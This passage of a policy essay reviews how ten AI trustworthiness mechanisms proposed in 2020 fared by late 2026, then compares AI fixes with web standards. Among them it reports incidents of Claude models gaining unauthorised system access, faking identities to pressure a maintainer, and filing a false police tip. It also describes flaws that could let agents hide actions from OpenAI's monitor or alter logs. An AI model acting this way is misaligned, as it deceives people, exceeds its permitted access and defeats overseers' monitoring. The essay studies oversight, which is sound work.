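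OpenAI controlled access more tightly. From 21 July to 11 August, one researcher from METR and one from Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, tested the system that monitors OpenAI's own AI agents. *Agents could have slipped past the OpenAI monitoring system* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they could read internal code and the monitor's instructions, but only on OpenAI's devices, on the premises and with an escort. METR's separate investigation of the Hugging Face hack was meant to last two days. OpenAI let the investigators return twice when the data proved insufficient, but it could have refused.

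Some of this secrecy is reasonable. Published instructions for evading a monitor would help people evade it. Auditors can also be hacked, and earlier in 2026 attackers stole one of METR's access keys for public models. But security does not explain Anthropic's November redactions, which the company said were meant to avoid helping other developers.

Audits are at the pilot stage. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have required the largest developers to undergo annual outside audits, whereas SB 53 only requires them to describe how far outside evaluators were involved. Anthropic has voluntarily gone further. In October 2026 it gave six METR employees workspace, company equipment and access to internal tools, but kept the right to require some redactions (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*). It also plans to give evaluators from several organisations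 access comparable to that of its own risk teams. Brundage has left OpenAI and now runs an institute that campaigns for audits of this kind.

### Red teams and bounties

The 2020 proposal was for AI developers to run red-team exercises, in which they attack their own systems to find weaknesses, and to share their methods. The first part has been widely adopted. Large developers routinely red-team their models, and since August 2025 the EU has required adversarial testing of new models that pose systemic risk.

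Companies have also begun to red-team the safeguards around their own agents. At OpenAI, two outside researchers estimated that 75% to 94% of the agent activity of the strongest models was eligible for monitoring. When the researchers arrived, the monitor did not cover reinforcement learning runs. A fault had left about 10% of eligible traffic from the company's coding agents unmonitored from May to July. OpenAI's staff had already found the fault, and they fixed it during the visit. Reuters' *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system* (2026) describes another weakness that could have let agents hide hundreds of recent actions from the monitor. OpenAI said it had patched every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but METR had not verified this.

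An earlier exercise at Anthropic had a milder result. METR (2026) reported in March that one of its researchers had found several new weaknesses in three weeks, but that none severely undermined the main claims in the company's sabotage risk report.

Companies' sharing of red-teaming findings has lagged behind the red teaming itself. The OpenAI exercise produced a 61-page report, which went to OpenAI's researchers and security staff, according to Rein and Kaufman's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026). The public version omits the details of the most serious weakness. Another company with a similar monitor might have the same flaw, but it would learn from the public version only that OpenAI's monitor once had a serious weakness.

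Software companies had long paid bounties to outsiders who reported security bugs, and "Toward Trustworthy AI Development" recommended that AI developers try the same for bias and safety problems. Twitter held the best-known bias bounty in 2021, for flaws in the program that cropped pictures in its feed. The winning entry showed that the program favoured faces that looked younger, slimmer and lighter-skinned. Twitter dismissed most of the team behind the contest after Elon Musk bought the company in 2022, and no large AI developer seems to have made bias bounties a regular practice.

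Safety bounties did better. Anthropic runs one that pays people who find "jailbreaks", ways of getting a model past its safeguards, and hundreds of people have taken part. The bounty may soon become less important. In February 2026 the company set a goal of building an internal method that could match all those participants combined at finding jailbreaks for chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records the goal as completed on 6 October, after a comparison with bounties that ran from April to September on its biological weapons safeguards.

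If the automated system is that good, it's a better way to find flaws than a bounty, because it can run every day. But a bounty also gives outsiders a recognised way to prove a company wrong. Anthropic built the automated system, ran the comparison and judged the result, so any improvement in testing comes with less outside scrutiny.

### Incidents, reported late or by someone else

When a company publicises its AI's failures, it alone is embarrassed, but its competitors also learn from them. Brundage and colleagues therefore asked for shared channels for reporting failures, ideally with a neutral body that would collect reports in confidence and remove company names. The Partnership on AI had already started a public database of incidents, which volunteers and contractors compiled from published reports.

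The EU and California have since passed laws requiring developers of the largest models to report serious incidents to officials, but these duties are narrow. California's did not cover the Hugging Face hack, and the public cannot see the reports the state receives.

Most of what the public knows about the incidents of 2026 therefore comes from companies' voluntary announcements. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents that the company reported on 30 July, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests. An outside contractor's test environment had mistakenly given the models internet access. Five days later, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that during its own testing Claude Mythos 5 had created fake identities to pressure a real software maintainer into approving malicious code.

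Anthropic published further examples from its evaluations and internal use, dated 9 October on its *Alignment* page. In one, a Claude model submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website in July. Fortune reported that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". The tip went to spam, so it did little harm, but the police could have acted on a more convincing one long before anyone told them where it came from.

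Voluntary disclosure has another weakness, which the 2020 paper anticipated. A company that publishes four incidents may have had forty, even if it shares incidents regularly. The law now requires some incident sharing, but outsiders still depend heavily on what companies notice and decide to tell them.

### Logs and explanations

An audit trail is a log of what a system did, and sometimes also of how its developer designed and tested it. In 2020, the model for audit trails was the flight recorder. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* asked standards bodies to set logging requirements for safety-critical uses of AI and publish them free of charge.

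AI companies now log their agents' work in detail, mainly because they can't find faults otherwise. In *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, Rein (2026) notes that the agents in recent incidents left much evidence in logs and in their written reasoning. In one case he cites, OpenAI's monitor flagged an agent within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but stopping the run took another two and a half hours.

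Unlike an aeroplane, which cannot tamper with its flight recorder, an AI agent that can edit files and run programs might alter its own log. Rein therefore wants companies to treat logging systems as critical to security. The Commission proposed postponing some of the EU AI Act's rules, including the requirement that high-risk systems record events automatically.

Interpretability researchers try to explain why a model behaves as it does. Brundage and colleagues asked companies and funders to support this work, particularly where it would help with risk assessment and audits. They expected that developers would eventually need to give auditors an adequate account of a model's behaviour before using it for certain sensitive tasks. This has not happened for general-purpose models, which companies release although nobody can fully explain how they work.

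Two leading interpretability teams have also become less ambitious. Google DeepMind's team moved from trying to reverse-engineer models to working on specific problems on which it could measure progress (Smith, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, 2025). Anthropic's team had aimed to understand the mechanisms of neural networks completely, but now favours work likely to improve safety within 18 months (Lindsey, *Interpretability team priorities update*, 2026).

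Part of the reason is that a model's written reasoning is becoming a less reliable guide to what the model is doing. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its steps, so a monitor that reads only the text may miss important steps. Anthropic now runs production monitors based on tools that translate a model's internal activity into text, but Lindsey does not consider these tools reliable enough to be the main defence. The 2020 paper warned that a clear explanation can create unjustified trust if it does not match what the model is doing, and this applies to these translations too.

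Interpretability has therefore been deployed, in a supporting role. But the monitors need access to the model's internal activity, so outsiders can use them on a closed model only if the developer grants that access.

### Privacy by arithmetic

Training data often contains facts about real people, and a model can sometimes reproduce them. Privacy-preserving machine learning covers several ways to prevent this. In federated learning, phones or hospitals train on their own data and send back only changes to the model. Encrypted computation lets a program work on data that its operator can't read. Differential privacy adds random noise, so that nobody can learn much about any one person from the result.

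Brundage and colleagues illustrate the last of these with a survey. Suppose a hospital asks 1,000 nurses whether they have ever hidden a medication error. Each tosses a coin in private. On heads she answers truthfully, and on tails she tosses again and lets the second coin decide between "yes" and "no". If *p* is the true share who have hidden an error, the expected share of "yes" answers is

*s* = *p*/2 + 1/4.

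If 300 nurses say yes, *s* is 0.30 and the hospital can estimate that *p* is about 10%. But three quarters of the nurses who said yes have hidden nothing, so a yes doesn't prove that a particular nurse has hidden something.

Training with differential privacy adds noise, so a model learns less from the same data. In 2025 Google released VaultGemma, a language model trained from scratch with differential privacy, and judged it comparable to ordinary models from about five years earlier. Phone keyboards have used federated learning since before 2020, and Google and Meta have published free privacy tools, which was much of what the 2020 proposal asked for. No large chatbot developer appears to train its main models with differential privacy throughout. Doing so would benefit the people whose data is used but leave the developer with a worse product to sell.

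### Chips, compute counts and university computers

Secure hardware protects data or a model from someone who already controls the rest of the computer, usually with a secure enclave, which is an isolated part of a processor. In 2020 enclaves existed on ordinary processors but not on specialised AI chips. In one test cited in the paper, training a small image model inside an enclave was about 5% slower, and the model's accuracy was 90.8% instead of 92.4%. Nvidia has since built comparable protection into its AI chips, starting with the H100. This helps sell the chips to customers with confidential data, and the signing keys used in location checks rely on the same kind of hardware. The paper envisaged a more ambitious guarantee, that a model would never leave a particular chip, but this has not become a normal condition of releasing a model.

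On compute measurement, the paper called for at least one laboratory to account for all the computation in a single project and report whether others could do the same. Laws now rely on a cruder figure, the total computation used to train a model. The paper also described a use that the laws neglect, in which an auditor could compare the computing power a company has with the amount it reports using, and ask what the rest was used for.

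That would require someone independent to see the records. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes figures on how the company allocates its computation, which is more than most developers publish. But Anthropic cancelled METR's check on this same subject. The evaluators it plans to bring in are supposed to monitor such figures, and if they can publish what they find, the 2020 proposal will get its first proper test.

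The last proposal was for governments to spend much more on computing power for academics, so that academics could test industry's claims. The US National Science Foundation started a pilot of a shared national resource in January 2024, and SB 53 set up a group to plan a public cluster in California. Britain has built a public supercomputer, Isambard-AI in Bristol, which cost £225 million and opened fully in 2025. Anthropic spends about as much on computation every three days, based on Epoch AI's estimate of nearly $10 billion a quarter.

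Even a much larger public computer would solve only part of the problem. With enough chips, academics can examine the internals of an open-weight model and check its developer's results, but to do the same with a closed model they also need the developer's permission.

### Which parts survived

Companies had their own reasons to adopt most of the mechanisms that spread. They red-team models and log agents to avoid expensive failures, and they count computation because they have to pay for it. Secure chips help sell cloud services. Several mechanisms developed more as ways for companies to find their own mistakes than as ways for outsiders to check them. Red-teaming became routine, but companies kept most of the findings private, and Anthropic can now look for jailbreaks without the public's help.

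Audits, bias bounties and university computing depended more on outsiders having money, access or legal power. Governments used legal power most clearly to require incident reporting, but they defined the duty so narrowly that it didn't cover the Hugging Face hack. METR's access at Anthropic and OpenAI is a partial exception, since no law required either company to let critics in. The companies may have wanted the credibility, even though letting critics in could bring bad publicity.

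Another reader could reasonably place several of the mechanisms in the table one step higher or lower. The OpenAI exercise counts here as red-teaming, though it was also a kind of audit. Interpretability counts as shipped because Anthropic uses it in production, but a stricter reader might call a secondary monitor at one company a pilot. Each mechanism gets the highest step it has reached in any major jurisdiction, which makes those that only the EU requires look more widely adopted than they are. The list is also not a random sample, because it favours mechanisms that its authors knew well and saw a next step for. None of the ten appears to have reached the last step, enforcement.

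| Mechanism | Request in 2020 | Status in December 2026 | What was weakened or left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside audits | A task force on how to run and fund them | Piloted | Companies choose the auditor and can redact the findings |
| Red-team exercises | Run them and share methods | Required by law in the EU for the largest models | Detailed findings mostly stay private |
| Bounties | Pilots for bias and safety flaws | Shipped for safety; piloted for bias | Bias bounties never became routine |
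| Incident sharing | More sharing, through common channels | Required by law in the EU and California | Narrow definitions; reports to officials are often confidential |
| Audit trails | Free standards for safety-critical uses | Shipped | The Commission proposed delaying the EU's logging duty |
| Interpretability | Research aimed at risk assessment and audits | Shipped as a secondary monitor | Full explanation is no longer the main goal; outsiders need permission |
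| Privacy-preserving machine learning | Shared tools and common benchmarks | Shipped | Little sign of use throughout the training of large chatbots |
| Secure hardware | Security features for AI chips | Shipped | Protects customers' data more than it helps outsiders check claims |
| Compute measurement | A detailed account of one project | Required by law, as a training total | Less detail, and little independent checking |
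| Computing for universities | Much more public funding | Shipped in Britain; piloted in the United States | Tiny beside industry's spending |

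## What the adopted fixes had in common

Self-interest explains much of what happened to the ten proposals of 2020, but a company's decision can also depend on its rivals, the law and how many others have to cooperate. The table codes 14 fixes on six such predictors, as of December 2026. Most large companies in the relevant market use the five fixes listed first. The table leaves out five of the 2020 proposals, such as interpretability and university computing, because they are too broad to code as single fixes.

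| Fix | Status | Does it achieve its purpose? | One actor can deploy it alone | Adopter gains | Users and rivals don't punish it | Law with a date and penalty | Ready and openly specified | No powerful opponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model cards | Widespread; partly required by law | Partly; few give results by group | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Red-teaming | Widespread; required by law in the EU | Partly; findings stay private | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes |
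| Signed records on AI images | Widespread; marking required by law | Partly; records get lost | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Image and audio watermarks | Widespread; marking required by law | Partly; detectors are scarce | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Robots.txt opt-outs | Widespread; partly required by law | Partly; copies elsewhere stay open | No | No | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes |
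| Text watermarks | Shipped; required by law in the EU | Little; editing removes them | Yes | No | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Incident reports to officials | Required by law | Little; definitions are narrow | Yes | No | No | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Reports of training compute | Required by law in the EU | Unknown; nothing published | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Display of signed records by social networks | Shipped | Little; labels are often missing | No | No | No | Partly | Partly | Yes |
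| Location checks on exported chips | Shipped by Nvidia | Unknown; no test against cheats | Partly | Partly | No | No | Partly | No |
| Safety bounties | Shipped | Partly; companies judge the results | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Outside audits | Piloted | Partly; companies can redact | No | Partly | Partly | No | Partly | Partly |
| Blockchain records for photographs | Shipped by Fox | Little; readers wanted other facts | No | Partly | No | No | Partly | Yes |
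| OpenAI's Media Manager | Proposed | No; apparently never released | Yes | No | Partly | No | No | Yes |

Working alone, a developer can write a model card, attack its own model, offer a bounty, mark its output, count its computation, report an incident or build an opt-out tool. Nvidia can write tracking software, but its customers have to run it. The other four fixes need partners. Social networks can display only records that someone else has signed, robots.txt works only if a site owner writes it and a crawler follows it, an auditor needs access, and a shared ledger needs several members.

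Red-teaming and bounties clearly benefit companies, because they find expensive faults early. Some other fixes bring smaller gains. Model cards help win business customers, and audits add credibility. Signatures and image watermarks help companies keep AI pictures out of their training data. Nvidia's tool helps customers run their data centres, and Fox's ledger may help it license articles. Text watermarks, visible labels, compute reports and incident reports mostly burden or embarrass companies, and both kinds of opt-out take away training data.

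No one seems to have stopped using a product because of a model card, a red-team exercise, a bounty, a compute report or an invisible image watermark. But photographers attacked Meta's labels, readers distrusted the word "blockchain", and foreign buyers may prefer untracked chips. Reporting an incident brings a company bad publicity, and an audit can embarrass it, though inviting audits may earn trust. A company that honors opt-outs leaves more data to rivals that ignore them, and text watermarks still put a company at a disadvantage outside the EU.

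EU law requires red-teaming of the largest models, compute notifications, incident reports, and marks in AI-generated pictures, sound and text. Three other duties count as partly required: documentation rules leave out most models, opt-outs bind developers only under certain conditions, and China's rules make platforms display the marks they find, but the American and EU rules do not yet do so. No law in force requires the other five.

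Model cards, bounties, compute counts, robots.txt and signed records all have usable public specifications or rules, although networks misread some signed records. The other fixes, apart from Media Manager, are usable but incomplete. Red-teaming and audits lack agreed methods, incident reports lack agreed definitions, watermark detectors differ between companies, altered photographs are hard to match to a ledger, and chip checks have no public test against a dishonest customer. OpenAI never showed that Media Manager could recognise altered works.

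Three of the fixes had powerful opponents. President Trump revoked the federal order on compute reports, Nvidia and the Chinese government both resisted chip tracking, and Governor Newsom vetoed a bill that would have required audits, although companies have since invited auditors in. The other fixes met complaints and delays, but no powerful party tried to stop them.

None of the five most widely used fixes has a powerful opponent, but neither do six of the other nine, so a lack of opposition isn't enough to make a fix widely used. Punishment separates the two groups best. Four of the five have a plain "yes" in that column, compared with two of the other nine. Hindsight may have influenced the codings, since it is easy to find a punishment once a fix has failed. A legal duty also can't explain why a fix has the status "required by law", because that status only restates the duty. The relevant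 test is whether companies use a fix more once a law requires it.

### Three paired comparisons

OpenAI had a text watermark and a detector ready for about a year by August 2024, and was divided over whether to release them, according to The Verge's *OpenAI won’t watermark ChatGPT text because its users could get caught*. It released a watermark in October 2026, two months after the EU's marking duty took effect. Because OpenAI already had a working technique in 2024, comparing 2024 with 2026 comes close to isolating the law's effect. But OpenAI also had a new design by 2026, and Google had meanwhile started to mark text voluntarily.

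A comparison between regions deals with both problems. In October 2026 OpenAI could have turned on the same watermark for ChatGPT users everywhere, but made it the default only in the EU. Anthropic also says that it and several other providers were adding text watermarks to comply with the Act. This is the best evidence in any of the AI cases that a law caused adoption, although it doesn't show whether companies acted because of the duty itself or because they were reassured that their rivals had to comply too.

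Signing and displaying Content Credentials involve the same standard and often the same file, but companies have different incentives to do each. A hidden record has little downside for an AI company, whereas a visible label can annoy the people who post on a social network. When OpenAI announced its support for the EU's marking code in June, in *Supporting Europe’s work in ensuring a trustworthy AI ecosystem* (2026), it could describe this as a continuation of years of work on provenance. Google both signs and displays credentials. It signed its models' images, but YouTube labelled only about half of Indicator's test files, so a general difference in attitude between companies can't explain the gap between signing and displaying.

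Comparing this pair mainly tests how much adoption depends on whether the adopter gains and whether users punish it. The two cases also differ in their need for partners, because Google can sign a file alone but YouTube cannot display a record that Meta never attached. California's duty on platforms, which starts in January 2027, should help separate these explanations. Labelling should improve quickly if networks have only lacked a reason to act, but the duty will achieve less if incompatible records are the main obstacle.

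Google tracked the chips in its own data centres without any law requiring it, while American lawmakers were still arguing about tracking exported chips. This pair is meant to compare a fix that one company can deploy alone with one that needs cooperation across borders. It is the weakest of the pairs because Google also gained security and had no foreign buyers to lose, so several predictors differed at once. Nvidia made its tool compulsory for some customers while Congress was considering a mandate, which suggests that a proposed law can have some effect before it passes.

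### Privacy signals and encryption on the web

Web standards provide older cases, whose outcomes are easier to judge. In *Necessary But Not Sufficient*, Cranor (2013) tells the history of the Platform for Privacy Preferences (P3P), which she worked on. P3P was designed to let websites publish their privacy policies in a form that software could read, so that browsers could compare them with users' preferences. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which writes many of the web's standards, published the specification in 2002 after five years of work. By then, the government pressure that had prompted the project had faded. The W3C had also dropped an early plan for browsers to negotiate with websites, partly because industry wasn't interested.

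P3P nevertheless reached about a third of the most popular websites because Microsoft gave them a reason to adopt it. By default, Internet Explorer 6 blocked cookies from third parties, such as advertising networks, unless they came with a short version of a P3P policy that the browser found acceptable. But the browser only checked for combinations of codes on a list of bad ones, so it accepted made-up codes such as "HONK", which was at one point Facebook's entire policy.

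In *Token Attempt*, Leon, Cranor and colleagues (2010) collected short P3P policies from 33,139 websites and found errors in 11,176, about a third. Thousands of sites had copied the same wrong policy, which the team traced to blog posts and a Microsoft support page. Microsoft's penalty had made websites publish policies, but nobody enforced their accuracy. By June 2012 no regulator had taken public action over a false P3P policy.

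Do Not Track was much simpler. The browser added one line to each request, asking the website not to track the user. EFF, a digital rights group, dates the proposal to 2009 and says it was suggested as an alternative to regulation. Safari and Firefox supported it in 2011, but websites did not change their behaviour. *Privacy Preference Signals* (Hils, Woods and Böhme, 2021) counts only nine companies that publicly committed to it.

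The advertising industry objected when Microsoft announced that Internet Explorer would send the Do Not Track signal by default. A major industry group then left the W3C talks, and the talks' former leader saw no workable path to a standard both sides would support, according to The Verge's *Do not tracks future in doubt as major ad group withdraws*. The working group closed in January 2019, citing insufficient deployment. A California law in force from 2014 addressed the signal but did not require websites to obey it, according to PPC Land. Apple removed the setting in 2019, arguing that trackers could use an unusual value to help identify a browser.

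Global Privacy Control (GPC), released in 2020, is also a single line that the browser sends. The main difference is that companies covered by California's privacy law must treat it as an instruction to stop selling or sharing the user's data. In February 2021, Hils and colleagues found it on only six of the 100,000 most popular websites. In 2022, California's settlement with the cosmetics retailer Sephora established that ignoring the signal broke the law, as the web-tracking survey *SoK* explains. Colorado and Connecticut have since brought cases too, and California will require every browser to include GPC from 2027, according to *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* (Kochar, Sugsavanvit and colleagues, 2026).

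Do Not Track and GPC are so similar technically that comparing them tests the effect of legal force better than any of the AI pairs does. Still, complying with GPC requires less of a website, which can stop selling data but continue to track visitors for itself. Public concern about privacy had probably also grown in the decade between them.

Legal force has not made GPC very effective. For *One String to Rule Them All*, Aziz and Wilson (2026) visited 7,896 popular websites from California in late 2025, first normally and then with three opt-out methods, including GPC. Every method reduced the loading of advertising material, such as tracking pixels, only slightly. Most of the advertisers (82.7%) never received either of the industry's standard records of a user's choice from the websites. These results don't prove that every site broke the law, because a website could load an advertiser's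 pixel without selling data, but they give a user who opts out little reason to feel protected. Since January 2026 California has also required websites to confirm that they have honoured the signal, but Grigsby (2026) complains in *GPC Opt Out* that many do so in the most confusing way possible.

The advertising industry had meanwhile built a signal it preferred, the Transparency and Consent Framework. It records what people click in cookie pop-ups, which gives companies evidence of the consent that EU privacy law may require. By February 2021 it was on 7,582 of the 100,000 most popular websites, and more than 600 advertising companies had joined. Hils and colleagues estimate that people had spent a total of at least 2,500 years clicking through one provider's pop-ups. The EU law created a demand for a signal, and the companies that had to obey it chose one that let them keep tracking people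 who clicked "accept".

Web encryption (HTTPS) turned out much better. It prevents others on the network from reading or changing what passes between a browser and a website. A site needs a certificate, which used to cost money and take some skill to install. *How to bring HTTPS to the masses?* (Aertsen, 2016) attributes slow adoption to technical complexity and poor economic incentives. In late 2015 the nonprofit service Let's Encrypt began issuing free certificates automatically. Google's Chrome browser began marking some unencrypted pages "Not secure" in January 2017, and all of them in July 2018.

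By April 2018, encryption protected most page visits, although this was because a minority of popular sites supported it (Thompson, Savage and colleagues, 2018). The lower cost and the warnings overlapped, so their effects are hard to separate. *Measuring HTTPS Adoption on the Web* (Felt, Barnes and colleagues, 2017) also mentions outreach and tools for developers.

HTTPS had an advantage over P3P because a browser can check a certificate and encrypt the connection itself, but it cannot check whether a company keeps its privacy promises. AI fixes also differ in whether outsiders can check compliance. A regulator can test whether a picture carries a watermark, but nobody can tell from outside whether a developer left a newspaper's articles out of its training data. Penalties are therefore more likely to make developers add watermarks than to make them honor opt-outs.

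### Research on how standards spread

The sociologist Everett Rogers argued in 1962 that people adopt innovations faster when they see a clear advantage and can try them on a small scale. Thaler and Aboba (2008), in *What Makes for a Successful Protocol?*, reached similar conclusions from eight case studies of internet technology. A new standard does best if it meets a real need and early adopters benefit before everyone else joins. It also helps if the people who do the work gain the most. This fits the difference in adoption between signing a picture and displaying someone else's signature.

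They found that technical quality had little effect on early success. WEP, the first common encryption for Wi-Fi, had serious flaws but spread because each network could use it independently and there was no alternative. Content Credentials also spread among AI companies despite weaknesses researchers found. *A Statistical Exploration of Protocol Adoption* adds that many standards have failed despite sound design and good purpose. Technical readiness is therefore probably closer to a minimum requirement for adoption than a cause of it.

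Companies move quickly when they benefit themselves, as they did with the Model Context Protocol, a recent standard that connects AI agents to tools and data. Kochar and colleagues found in 2026 that 16 of 22 leading technology and AI companies used it in their own products, though no law required it. They may have adopted it partly because it isn't a governance tool.

There is less research on AI governance itself. *Why AI Governance Frameworks Are Hard to Adopt* (2026) examines why organisations that know about the voluntary risk framework from NIST, the US standards agency, don't really apply it. It tests the framework on a consumer-lending example with four job roles, two AI systems and three difficult cases, and argues that a framework is valuable only if people have the responsibility, evidence and authority to act on it. The test is a controlled exercise, so it can't show how common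 this problem is. But it points to a weakness in coding a whole company as the "adopter", because a company may benefit from a good model card while the engineer who has to write it gains nothing.

Thaler and Aboba also advise waiting about five to ten years before calling a standard a failure. Text watermarks at Anthropic and OpenAI are only months old.

### Three objections

Legislators may choose fixes that industry can already adopt at little cost, and the law may then be credited with adoption that would have happened anyway. California's SB 53 largely made an existing practice compulsory, and the EU's marking code dropped its firm duties on model developers before companies signed. The best counterargument is that some laws required things companies had resisted. OpenAI had held back its text watermark, and advertisers had fought a signal very similar to GPC. This counterargument doesn't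 apply to model cards, which were widespread before any law required documentation.

Another objection is that 14 cases cannot separate six causes. Even with yes-or-no codings, six predictors allow 64 combinations, so at least 50 of them have no case. The predictors also affect each other, as when a legal duty stops rivals from profiting by holding out. Paired comparisons help by keeping some things constant, but the objection has no statistical answer. More data might not solve it either, since Hils and colleagues had thousands of websites and still could not explain much of the variation in which ones adopted the industry's signal. The cases support the claim that a legal duty can lead a company to adopt a working technique it already has, but not a ranking of all six predictors.

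Finally, companies may adopt a fix only after someone has weakened it. Model cards spread without the group-by-group results that were their main purpose, the chip bill gained support after losing its more ambitious controls, and GPC is a narrower request than Do Not Track was. But California extended its AI Transparency Act to platforms and camera makers, though it also delayed the law, and HTTPS spread with its encryption intact.

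For most of the AI fixes, though, I don't see how to show that weakening them was unnecessary, because the stronger versions have rarely been tried. No government has required chips to stop working without a licence, and no large model-sharing site seems to have refused models whose cards lack results by group.
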